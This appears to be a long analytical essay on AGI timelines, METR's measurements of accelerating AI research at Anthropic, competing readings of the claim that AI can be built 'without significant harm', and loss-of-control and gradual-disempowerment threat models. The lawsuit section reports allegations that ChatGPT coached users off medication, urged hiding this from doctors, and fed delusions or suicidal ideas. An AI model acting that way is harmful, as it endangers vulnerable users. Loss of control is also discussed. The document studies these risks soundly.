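| **Amodei**, October 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | Capability | Not by June, on his own account |
| **Altman**, January 2025 | In 2025 agents may "materially change the output of companies" | Use | Agents arrived, but few companies could show the change |
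| **Amodei**, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months and "essentially all" in twelve | Use | Missed |
| **Hassabis**, March 2025 | AGI-like abilities emerge over "five to 10 years" | Capability | Open |
| **Altman**, October 2025 | An AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028 | Capability | OpenAI declared the intern goal met, by its own measurements; the rest is open |

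Musk has the worst record of the five. He gave firm dates and missed them, and at Davos in January 2026 he moved the date again, to the end of 2026 or 2027.

Amodei's prediction about code is the easiest to check because it had numbers and short deadlines. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes a company study from August 2025, five months after the prediction, in which Anthropic's engineers reported that they could fully delegate at most 20% of their tasks to Claude. Delegating a task is a stricter test than letting AI write the code, but even in May 2026 Anthropic put Claude's share of its merged code at a little over 80%. Amodei was wrong about the date, but he was much closer to the truth than anyone who had expected AI to be writing only short snippets by 2026.

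Many of the other predictions were hard to get wrong. A forecast that something "could" happen "as early as" a given year is consistent with almost any outcome, so the forecaster deserves little credit if it does happen. Legg's prediction is more impressive because he gave a probability distribution for the date of AGI at a time when few scientists took the idea seriously, and he has kept his estimate at about a 50% chance by 2028 ever since.

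### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has the best-known measure of how fast AI capability is growing. Ordinary tests can't track a long trend, because models soon answer nearly every question correctly and the harder test that follows has a different scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR avoids this problem by ranking tasks from several tests by how long each takes a human expert, from a second to a working day or more. METR runs a model on the tasks, fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which is called its 50% time horizon.

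Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at an 80% success rate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A five-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can safely work alone for five hours, and an employer who needs the work to be right four times in five would care about the shorter horizon.

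METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, a 3.3-fold increase each year. After METR updated its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimated recent growth at tenfold a year. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of companies' computing spending and could no longer grow so quickly.

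The measure has since reached its ceiling. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, but only 31 take eight hours or longer. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it says any figure above 16 hours is unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that they are increasingly expensive to build and validate. Timing a month-long task, for example, means paying an expert to work on it for a month.

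If the horizon was 16 hours in the spring of 2026, it would take about 3.4 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours. That would happen in mid-2027 if horizons double every four months, or in early 2028 if they double every seven. Neither date is a forecast for AGI, because METR's tasks have clear goals and most jobs are messier. According to a study in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent agents that passed SWE-bench Verified, a programming test.

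### When AI speeds up its own development

A trend line assumes that the causes of past progress will carry on at the same pace. Recursive self-improvement could make progress much faster.

Better algorithms let a company train a more capable model on the same chips, and that model then helps researchers find better algorithms. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before. If a 10% gain leads to a further 6%, then 3.6% and so on, the gains shrink and add up to 25%. If a 10% gain instead leads to 11%, then 12.1%, the gains keep growing until something else runs out.

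Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors make this precise in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They call acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In their simplest calibrated model, this requires

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

Here *r* is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, *e* is how much a more capable model adds to research effort, and *c* is how much better algorithms raise capability. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

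The paper sets *r* at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It sets *c* at 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On this scale, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Cunningham and his co-authors estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and think this figure has been rising. Multiplying 9% by 6.5 gives a feedback strength of about 0.6, as in the example where gains die away.

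The data behind this result are thin. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and nothing else changes, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7%, which the 9% estimate already exceeds. But OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If so, research effort may be growing faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold.

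Even fully automated research might not lead to an "intelligence explosion", mainly because of diminishing returns. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set one off. But ideas get harder to find, so automated researchers might need to put in ever more effort just to keep progress steady, as people have in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

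Researchers also need chips and time to test their ideas. By one estimate, 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An AI that has a thousand good ideas a day is not much more useful than one that has fifty if the company can test only twenty. A faster AI also can't shorten an experiment that has to run for three weeks.

Progress can also speed up briefly and then slow. AI is likely to be best at improving what is easy to check, such as the small programs that run calculations on a chip. If one of these programs already uses half of the chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. In the model, AI can also become excellent at improving algorithms while remaining ordinary at other work. Capability would then accelerate in the laboratory without a matching change in the economy.

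### What METR found at Anthropic

Until this autumn, outsiders had to estimate the feedback mostly from public figures. From August 12 to October 29, METR's staff studied it inside Anthropic to find out whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of any change was due to AI. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. They had test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, algorithms and staffing, and they held about 15 interviews.

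METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was less certain in its overall judgement and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

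METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, although Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had suggested in the spring that an unusually large training run might explain the jump in ability with Mythos. METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but METR is very uncertain about that number and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

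Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The index relies on tasks that are easy to grade, so it may exaggerate general progress. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. METR also gives reasons it might have underestimated the change, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

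In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate, saying that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, with good reason. METR's summer 2025 progress report describes its experiment from that year, in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much they help.

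Anthropic reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR uses this figure, rather than what staff say, to estimate how much more productive Anthropic's researchers have become. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), Kwa applies a standard economic formula and calculates that if coding once took half of a researcher's time, the researcher is now about √8, or 2.8, times as productive. The estimate would be too high if the new code is wordier than the old.

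In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result. Better algorithms are only one source of capability, so the search for them must have sped up by perhaps two to three times for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because ideas have been getting harder to find. Her answer depends heavily on the equal weights. If labour counted for only a third, researchers would have to work 8 to 27 times as fast even before that last adjustment, which would be a reason to look for other causes of the speed-up.

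Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The doubled pace alone cannot support that conclusion. If each gain produces another half its size, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which is 2. Feedback well below the self-sustaining level could therefore double the pace of progress without raising it further. The pace would also double on the way to an explosion, so the important question is whether it keeps rising in 2027. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study.

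The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that an intelligence explosion has begun. In his September essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, he interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, when they should be improving if models were rapidly becoming better researchers. Naam wrote before METR's report, but Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support a similar view, because their rate of progress may not have changed apart from a jump with Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

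Naam and METR could both be right if AI is improving quickly at work that a computer can grade and slowly at the rest of research. METR's interviews fit this explanation. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's understanding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training. But Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it might soon be able to.

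### What the forecasting groups predict

The forecasting groups' dates run from 2027 to 2116, partly because they ask about different things.

| Group | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Futures Project**, April 2025 | AI outperforms the best human programmers, then becomes superintelligent | Early 2027, then late 2027, in its scenario |
| **Metaculus**, July 2026 | One system passes a set of mostly text-based tests | August 2028 |
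| **Metaculus**, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including a robotic one | October 2032 |
| **Forecasting Research Institute**, spring 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
| **AI Impacts**, autumn 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
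| **AI Impacts**, autumn 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published its dates in *AI 2027*, a story about one plausible course of events. Most of its authors expected things to take somewhat longer than the story describes. The story depends on recursive self-improvement, so METR's report is directly relevant to it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is now several months ahead of the story's schedule. In February, Kwa simplified the group's forecasting model to eight parameters, and his version predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

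Metaculus is a website that combines the forecasts of anyone who wants to take part. Its forecasts for the two questions are four years apart mainly because the questions require a system to do different things. The easier one includes playing an old Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder one requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car, so being able to do every office job would not be enough. Both questions concern capability, and neither requires any company to use the system.

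The Forecasting Research Institute's panel looks far more sceptical, but it uses a very demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must be better than 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, including those where it has had little training data. The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives this century. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so they put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 40%. The institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

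AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task and when they would be able to do every occupation. The dates by which the combined answers reached a 50% chance are 69 years apart. Yet an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and both questions asked what would be possible, not what employers would adopt. The researchers evidently had no settled view of the date, and their answers depended heavily on the wording. Their views also change quickly, since the date for "every task" had been 2060 in a similar survey only a year earlier.

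Almost all these forecasts are older than METR's report. The researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey in 2023 had not seen a model that could work alone for an hour, and their answers are now mostly useful as a record of how experts misjudge the pace of change.

### Whether insiders know better

Company leaders know things that outside forecasters do not. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Outsiders who had seen only public models were surprised by METR's findings. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. People inside the companies deserve extra weight on what the best models will be able to do in the next six to twelve months.

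Their agreement about more distant dates is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away is unlikely to found or join a company to build it. If a thousand people study the same evidence and the ten most optimistic start AI companies, those ten will agree whatever the evidence supports. Legg held his view about 2028 before any of today's models existed, so he cannot have based it on private data.

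Predicting that transformative AI is near attracts investors and staff, which is a reason to discount companies' predictions, but companies sometimes have reasons to play down their progress as well. In August Anthropic wrote in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. Under Anthropic's own safety policy, a speed-up by a factor of two would count as a dramatic acceleration if AI was plausibly the cause.

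Inside knowledge is least useful for predicting adoption. Nobody at Anthropic has private data on how soon hospitals, courts and banks will trust an AI agent, and the predictions Amodei and Altman made about use in 2025 were too early. Anthropic is less definite than its chief executive about when models will build and train their successors. A timeline in its *When AI builds itself* (2026) ends with that stage and dates it "20XX?".

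## What "without significant harm" means

What the safety claim promises depends on the word "significant", which people use in at least five ways.

### Five readings of the safety claim

*No serious harm*, the strictest reading, means AI kills nobody, injures nobody badly and ruins nobody's life. *No catastrophe* means only that AI never causes something like an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control. *Net benefit* means the good outweighs the bad, as with a vaccine that saves thousands of people and very rarely causes a dangerous reaction. *Limited risk* means the chance of a disaster stays below a figure the developer stated in advance. *Less harm than rivals* means the world ends up better off than if someone else had built the technology.

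People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether AI was safe. Suppose AI helps discover drugs that save ten million lives, and a terrorist uses it to start a pandemic that kills two million. AI has brought a net benefit in lives saved, but it has also caused a catastrophe.

A stated limit on risk applies to the chance of disaster beforehand, not to the outcome. If the limit were one in a thousand, a company that ran a one-in-ten risk would have broken it even if nobody was hurt, while a one-in-a-million risk would have been within it even if the disaster happened.

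The easiest standard to meet is causing less harm than a rival would have. A company would meet it if its AGI killed a billion people and a rival's would have killed two billion. This standard is also the hardest to check, because nobody could confirm what the rival's AGI would have done if it never existed.

### Which readings the companies rely on

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Taken literally, that requires everyone to gain, which is a stricter standard than net benefit. But in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) explain OpenAI's plan by comparing AI to electricity, whose benefits they admit reached people unevenly. Among other evidence that electricity was worth having, they cite average lifespan, which rose by about 23 years between the 1920s, when power lines were reaching rural American towns, and the end of the century. An average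 can support a claim of net benefit without showing that everyone gained.

Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also compare AI with cars, which they say became broadly beneficial only after societies added seatbelts, traffic laws and crash tests. Road crashes still kill more than a million people a year worldwide, so the comparison supports the safety claim only if large benefits can outweigh a very large number of deaths. In the same essay, they call for an international organisation to reduce catastrophic risk, a goal that does not cover ordinary accidents.

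Amodei's promise that the right choices can make the risks "very small" is closest to limited risk, but nobody can check it without a number. He uses a different standard when he argues against stopping. In a passage of his January essay that the blogger Lockwood quotes, Amodei writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. This argument concerns rivals and could be correct even if the risks were enormous.

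Anthropic has also changed how it describes the burden of proof. In 2023, it wrote that it should act as though AI might be very hard to make safe unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that much more significant action would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. The critic Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that this reverses the burden. The first statement concerned Anthropic's own conduct, while the second came in a passage mostly about government rules, so the two are not quite parallel. Still, when the evidence is unclear, the later rule favours carrying on, rather than caution as the earlier one did.

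It can be honest to read "without significant harm" in several ways, because someone who runs an AI company has to answer questions about both a teenager's death and human extinction, and no single standard suits both. But the answer to one question can't settle the other. A cure for cancer would not show that a chatbot was safe for children, nor would making chatbots safe show that people could control a superintelligence.

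### The causes of harm

Harms from AI also differ in their causes, and therefore in what might prevent them. In the table, obedience means perfect alignment.

| Cause | How the harm comes about | Would obedience prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control** | A system acts against people's wishes and they can't stop it | Yes |
| **Misuse** | Someone uses a working system to attack others | No, unless the developer makes it refuse |
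| **Economic disruption** | Employers replace workers faster than the workers can find other jobs | No |
| **Concentration of power** | A few people control AI and, through it, everyone else | No, and it could make things worse |
| **Gradual disempowerment** | Economies and governments stop needing people, then stop serving them | No |

Amodei (2026) lists similar dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and that a company can run in millions of copies. He then imagines a country of 50 million such geniuses appearing in about 2027. The geniuses might be hostile, or terrorists might recruit them. A dictator or a company might use them to seize power. Even if they only traded peacefully, they might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth, and the rapid changes they brought might destabilise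 societies in unforeseen ways.

Amodei is most concrete about misuse. Few people have both the wish to kill at random and the skill to make a biological weapon, and he fears that AI will give a disturbed loner the ability of a trained virologist. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make genetic material to order supplied a sequence from the 1918 flu virus. Anthropic runs a second program, called a classifier, to block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. He says this adds close to 5% to the cost of running some models, and he worries that rivals will skip it to save money. Later in the year, he wrote that serious cyber risks had arrived and that biological ones might soon follow.

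*The Adolescence of Technology* omits information needed to judge the safety claim. Amodei gives no probabilities and says he doesn't mean to suggest that any of the risks are even likely, so his list can't show that the risk is below any limit. Mowshowitz objects that the essay treats the abilities of its imagined country as fixed, when its 50 million geniuses would soon design much better AI, creating a greater danger than the one Amodei describes. In January, Amodei also called stopping or substantially slowing AI untenable and offered no plan for developing the means to do so. His autumn essays on pacing partly filled that gap.

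Mowshowitz also finds a gap in Amodei's discussion of the economy. Amodei worries that a few people will become too rich, but if AI systems do most of the work and make most of the decisions, wealth and influence could pass to the systems themselves.

### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even without a hostile machine, a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a plot.

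The argument starts with why societies serve people at all, however badly. People deliberately steer societies by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But companies and governments also need people. In the United States, about 60% of national output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. A café owner, for example, needs staff to make the coffee and customers with wages to buy it. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives it a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content.

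AI could remove the need for human workers. A company that waits for a person to approve each decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide in seconds. AI systems can work day and night without wages, and a company can copy a trained system, which it can't do with an experienced accountant. Young people who expect AI to take over accountancy may not train for it, which would leave employers with fewer accountants to hire and a stronger reason to automate.

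As AI takes over more work, less money reaches people through wages. Unless governments or owners share the profits, people can buy less, and companies have less reason to make what people want. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages first rise, then collapse before AI has taken over every task. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that people were keeping their role in the economy.

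Governments' incentives change too, because a state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated, healthy or free. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with oil states, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and consent. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show that democracy must fail. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth, though it was already a democracy when it found the oil.

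AI could also remove a similar safeguard in culture. Harmful ideas have always needed living believers, so a creed that destroyed its believers' communities tended to disappear with them. AI systems could write, spread and act on ideas that no human believes, so an idea could do far more harm and still survive.

The changes also make one another harder to resist. Rich AI companies can lobby governments and shape public opinion. If a government instead taxes those companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they rely on a government that no longer needs them, so they may have little left to bargain with.

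Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet their basic needs. Suppose people's income grows by 3% a year and the economy by 20%. After 20 years, people are 1.8 times as rich, but the economy is 38 times as large. If they received all of the economy's income at the start, they would now receive less than 5% of it. Many of them might be happy with that. But if the price of land rose as fast as the economy, their income would buy about a twentieth as much land as before. People who had been comfortable could then be unable to afford somewhere to live, even though no one had decided to harm them.

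Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a chain of plausible steps, and they give no date or probability for the whole chain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a related scenario, notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They also require AI to replace people at nearly everything. As long as nurses and electricians do work that no machine can, they can strike, so the weak links that slow economic growth would also protect people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching labour's share of output as one warning sign, and by their own figures it has been very stable for over a century. But it could stay stable until quite late if AI took over the last essential jobs quickly.

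### The lawsuits over chatbots

The lawsuits over chatbots mix established facts with allegations, which are one side's account until a court tests them.

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026, and a medical examiner attributed her death to the epilepsy. Her parents sued OpenAI on October 27. *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, by City News Service, reports their allegations that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medicine over about 25 days and at times encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. *The New York Times* reviewed her conversations and found that she expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had withdrawn the model involved and newer ones were better at recognising emergencies. No court had ruled on the allegations when City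 News Service reported the suit.

Other cases are also in dispute. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies causing his death and blames his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, sued in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced harmful ideas about life and death and never alerted them when he raised suicide, 23 days before he died, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, announced two other suits against OpenAI at the same time. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) cites a Reuters report that eight states have also sued.

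Some of these claims may fail. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors had already dropped their case against her because they thought the evidence was insufficient. Some users will also die soon after a conversation by coincidence, since OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*). A count of deaths therefore proves little, and the conversations are much better evidence.

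One proven case would refute the strictest reading of the safety claim, but not the claim of net benefit. If, hypothetically, ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to one in a million of those 300 million people and persuaded one in 100,000 to see a doctor in time, it would endanger 300 people a week and help 3,000. Habib's father accepts that AI will help to cure cancer, but asks why that requires it to talk to children. He doesn't accept net benefit as an answer to his complaint, and he has a point, because OpenAI could keep ChatGPT away from children without giving up cancer research.

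Whether such deaths would count as alignment failures depends on the case. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a chatbot can explain why it should not feed a user's delusions and then feed them anyway. That would be an alignment failure. But Wan's lawyers point to OpenAI's published rules for its models, which let users override the guidance on medical advice but not the ban on reproducing copyrighted text. If those priorities were the problem, a model that followed them more faithfully would not have protected her.

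Comparing a company with its rivals requires different evidence. An *Observer* investigation on the Pulitzer Center's website found that some mainstream chatbots, including Musk's Grok, appeared far more likely than others to harm vulnerable users. This is journalism rather than a court's finding, but a company whose chatbot is more likely to harm users than its competitors' can't easily claim that building it made the world safer.

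### Young workers

In January, Amodei forecast that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used payroll records to show that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, while older workers in the same occupations had done better. They put the relative decline at 13%. They also found that overall employment kept growing, so they do not claim that AI has caused mass unemployment.

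Other economists doubt that AI explains the gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Both would have hurt young programmers even without ChatGPT. The Stanford economists answer that the gap remains when they compare workers within the same company. That rules out a shock that affects everyone there equally, but not the possibility that companies saved money by hiring fewer junior programmers. Employers might also hire fewer young people because they expect AI to improve, so AI could cause the gap before it can do the work.

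AI probably explains part of the gap, but it is not settled how much. Even if AI explained the whole gap, the harm would fall far short of a catastrophe. Whether the harm is serious depends on how long it lasts. A graduate who finds another job in three months loses much less than one who never starts a career.

### An obedient system in the hands of a dictator

A dictator who wants to massacre protesters needs soldiers who will shoot, and some may refuse. Amodei argues that this dependence on soldiers limits how cruel today's autocracies can be, and that AI could end it. He worries most about AI used for autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic planning. A system perfectly aligned with the dictator's wishes would not refuse any of this work. Its developer could train it to refuse, but the dictator might then hire a different developer or build his own system.

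Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might seize power this way, followed by democracies that lead in AI, other autocracies, and AI companies. Mowshowitz finds it curious that the companies rank only fourth.

An obedient AGI could be dangerous even before anyone used it. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues that a nuclear-armed government would see a rival's AGI as a threat whether the rival could control it or not. A controllable AGI might give the rival power over everyone else, so the government would have a reason to sabotage or attack the project before it was finished.

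### An economy that no longer needs workers

Amodei thinks powerful AI might bring sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year. At 15%, an economy doubles about every five years, so there could easily be enough for everyone. The difficulty is how people would get a share if nobody needed their work.

Economists often answer that people would still have a comparative advantage in something. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring him, because an hour she spends typing is an hour away from her clients. Amodei replies that this may not hold if AI is thousands of times more productive than people. If an hour of a person's work were worth ten cents to a company and checking it cost twenty, the company would not take the work even for free. If hiring the person were still worthwhile, the wage might be too low to live on.

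Such an economy could bring an enormous net benefit if its gains were generously redistributed, but without that redistribution people could go hungry even while data centres were more productive than ever. Either way, workers would lose the power to halt the economy, and Amodei himself writes that democracy may stop working if that happens.

### What each case would contradict

The table is based on the assumption that each case is real. For the lawsuits, this would mean that a court has found that ChatGPT caused a death. For young workers, it would mean that AI has caused lasting unemployment.

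| Case | No serious harm | No catastrophe | Net benefit | Limited risk | Less harm than rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deaths linked to chatbots** | Contradicts | Does not | Not by itself | Only if the limit covers single deaths | Only if rivals' chatbots are safer |
| **Young workers shut out of careers** | Contradicts | Does not | Not by itself | Only if the limit covers jobs | Only if rivals would have automated fewer |
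| **A dictator's obedient AI** | Contradicts | Contradicts, if his rule is vast or permanent | Very likely contradicts | Only if the odds were above the limit beforehand | Not if a rival would have supplied him |
| **An economy without workers** | Contradicts, if people lose their livelihoods | Contradicts, if people permanently lose influence | Depends on who gets the wealth | Only if the limit covers it and the odds were above it | Not if rivals would have built the same economy |

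If "without significant harm" means that a company does no more harm than its rivals would have, the claim is false only when the rivals would have done better, so it offers little reassurance. A promise to limit risk is almost as easy to satisfy if the company may choose which harms to count. A developer could keep to a strict limit on the risk of engineered pandemics and never consider the effect on wages.

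A perfectly aligned system could still serve a dictator or put millions of people out of work, so alignment alone can't guarantee that AI won't cause serious harm or a catastrophe. Whether AI brings a net benefit depends on who owns it and how governments share the gains. A company that claims the total risk is below a limit must also estimate what people will do with a system that works, and one that claims to have done less harm than its rivals needs evidence about them. Alignment is still necessary, because the other protections wouldn't help much against a superintelligence that nobody could control.

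Refusals and other safeguards help against misuse, but *Keep The Future Human* points out that they don't prevent harms from permitted uses. No filter will stop a bank from replacing its clerks with AI, because that is one of the uses the bank pays for. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise concludes that preventing a gradual loss of control depends in large part on how society adopts AI systems and whether people can still meet their needs, not just on the systems themselves.

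### Whether institutions can handle the rest

Company leaders can accept this and reply that engineers were never supposed to prevent all harm on their own. Altman and Pachocki use the term "AI resilience" for the organisations, systems and people that help society withstand disruption and recover from it. They want power spread widely, with a personal AGI for everyone on Earth, and an international body that could help the world slow frontier development when safety falls behind. Amodei's proposals include laws that make developers disclose more about their models, restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and faster vaccines and cleaner indoor air to defend against biological attacks.

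For jobs, Amodei wants better data, companies that use AI to do more with the same staff, and eventually large-scale government intervention. He also says the wealthy have a duty to help, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) finds these remedies more worth reading than Amodei's warnings. Amodei calls all his proposals on jobs ways to buy time.

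Many of these measures would help, but some work against each other. Giving everyone a powerful AI makes it harder for a dictator to monopolise the technology, but also easier for a terrorist to get it. If one person in ten million would use it to attempt mass murder, there would be 800 such people among eight billion users. Defensive AI might stop most of them, but a single successful attack with a contagious disease could still kill many people. Amodei also doubts that good AI systems will reliably restrain bad ones, because most may come from a few similar models, so a flaw in one could appear in many at once.

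Widespread ownership protects people better against poverty than against loss of influence. People who held shares in AI companies would still have an income after their wages disappeared. But Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which owned a great deal at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

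Kulveit and colleagues would tax AI's revenues, require people to make the most important decisions, and develop AI delegates that argue for individual people's interests. They expect companies to evade costly rules and countries that hold back to fall behind, so they regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps. They also think nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. That is a reason to doubt that institutions will manage by default, but it doesn't show that they can't learn to.

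Altman and Pachocki's comparison with cars suggests that institutions can make a technology safer, but that doing so can take decades. The United States did not require seatbelts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after Ford introduced the Model T. Institutions would have to learn more quickly with AI. Amodei wrote in January that powerful AI could be one or two years away.

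## Why people who feared AGI founded companies to build it

Shane Legg, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever all warned that AGI could go disastrously wrong, and each helped found a company to build it. Their reasons appear in essays, founding announcements and, in OpenAI's case, private emails that became public through a lawsuit. They relied on much the same argument each time, though they rarely set it out in full.

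### DeepMind

Legg gave his reasons at the end of his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), two years before he, Hassabis and Suleyman founded DeepMind in London. He wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power. If people prepared carefully, he thought, they might avert disaster and bring about "an age of prosperity unlike anything seen before". In a 2011 interview with the blogger Alexander Kruel, he called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

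Hassabis talked more about the benefits. DeepMind's early slogan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Maureen Dowd's 2017 article on Musk in *Vanity Fair* describes a conversation in the company's first years in which Hassabis told Musk that superintelligence was the most important project in the world. Musk replied that this was one reason to colonise Mars, so that people would have somewhere to flee, and Hassabis said that the AI would follow them.

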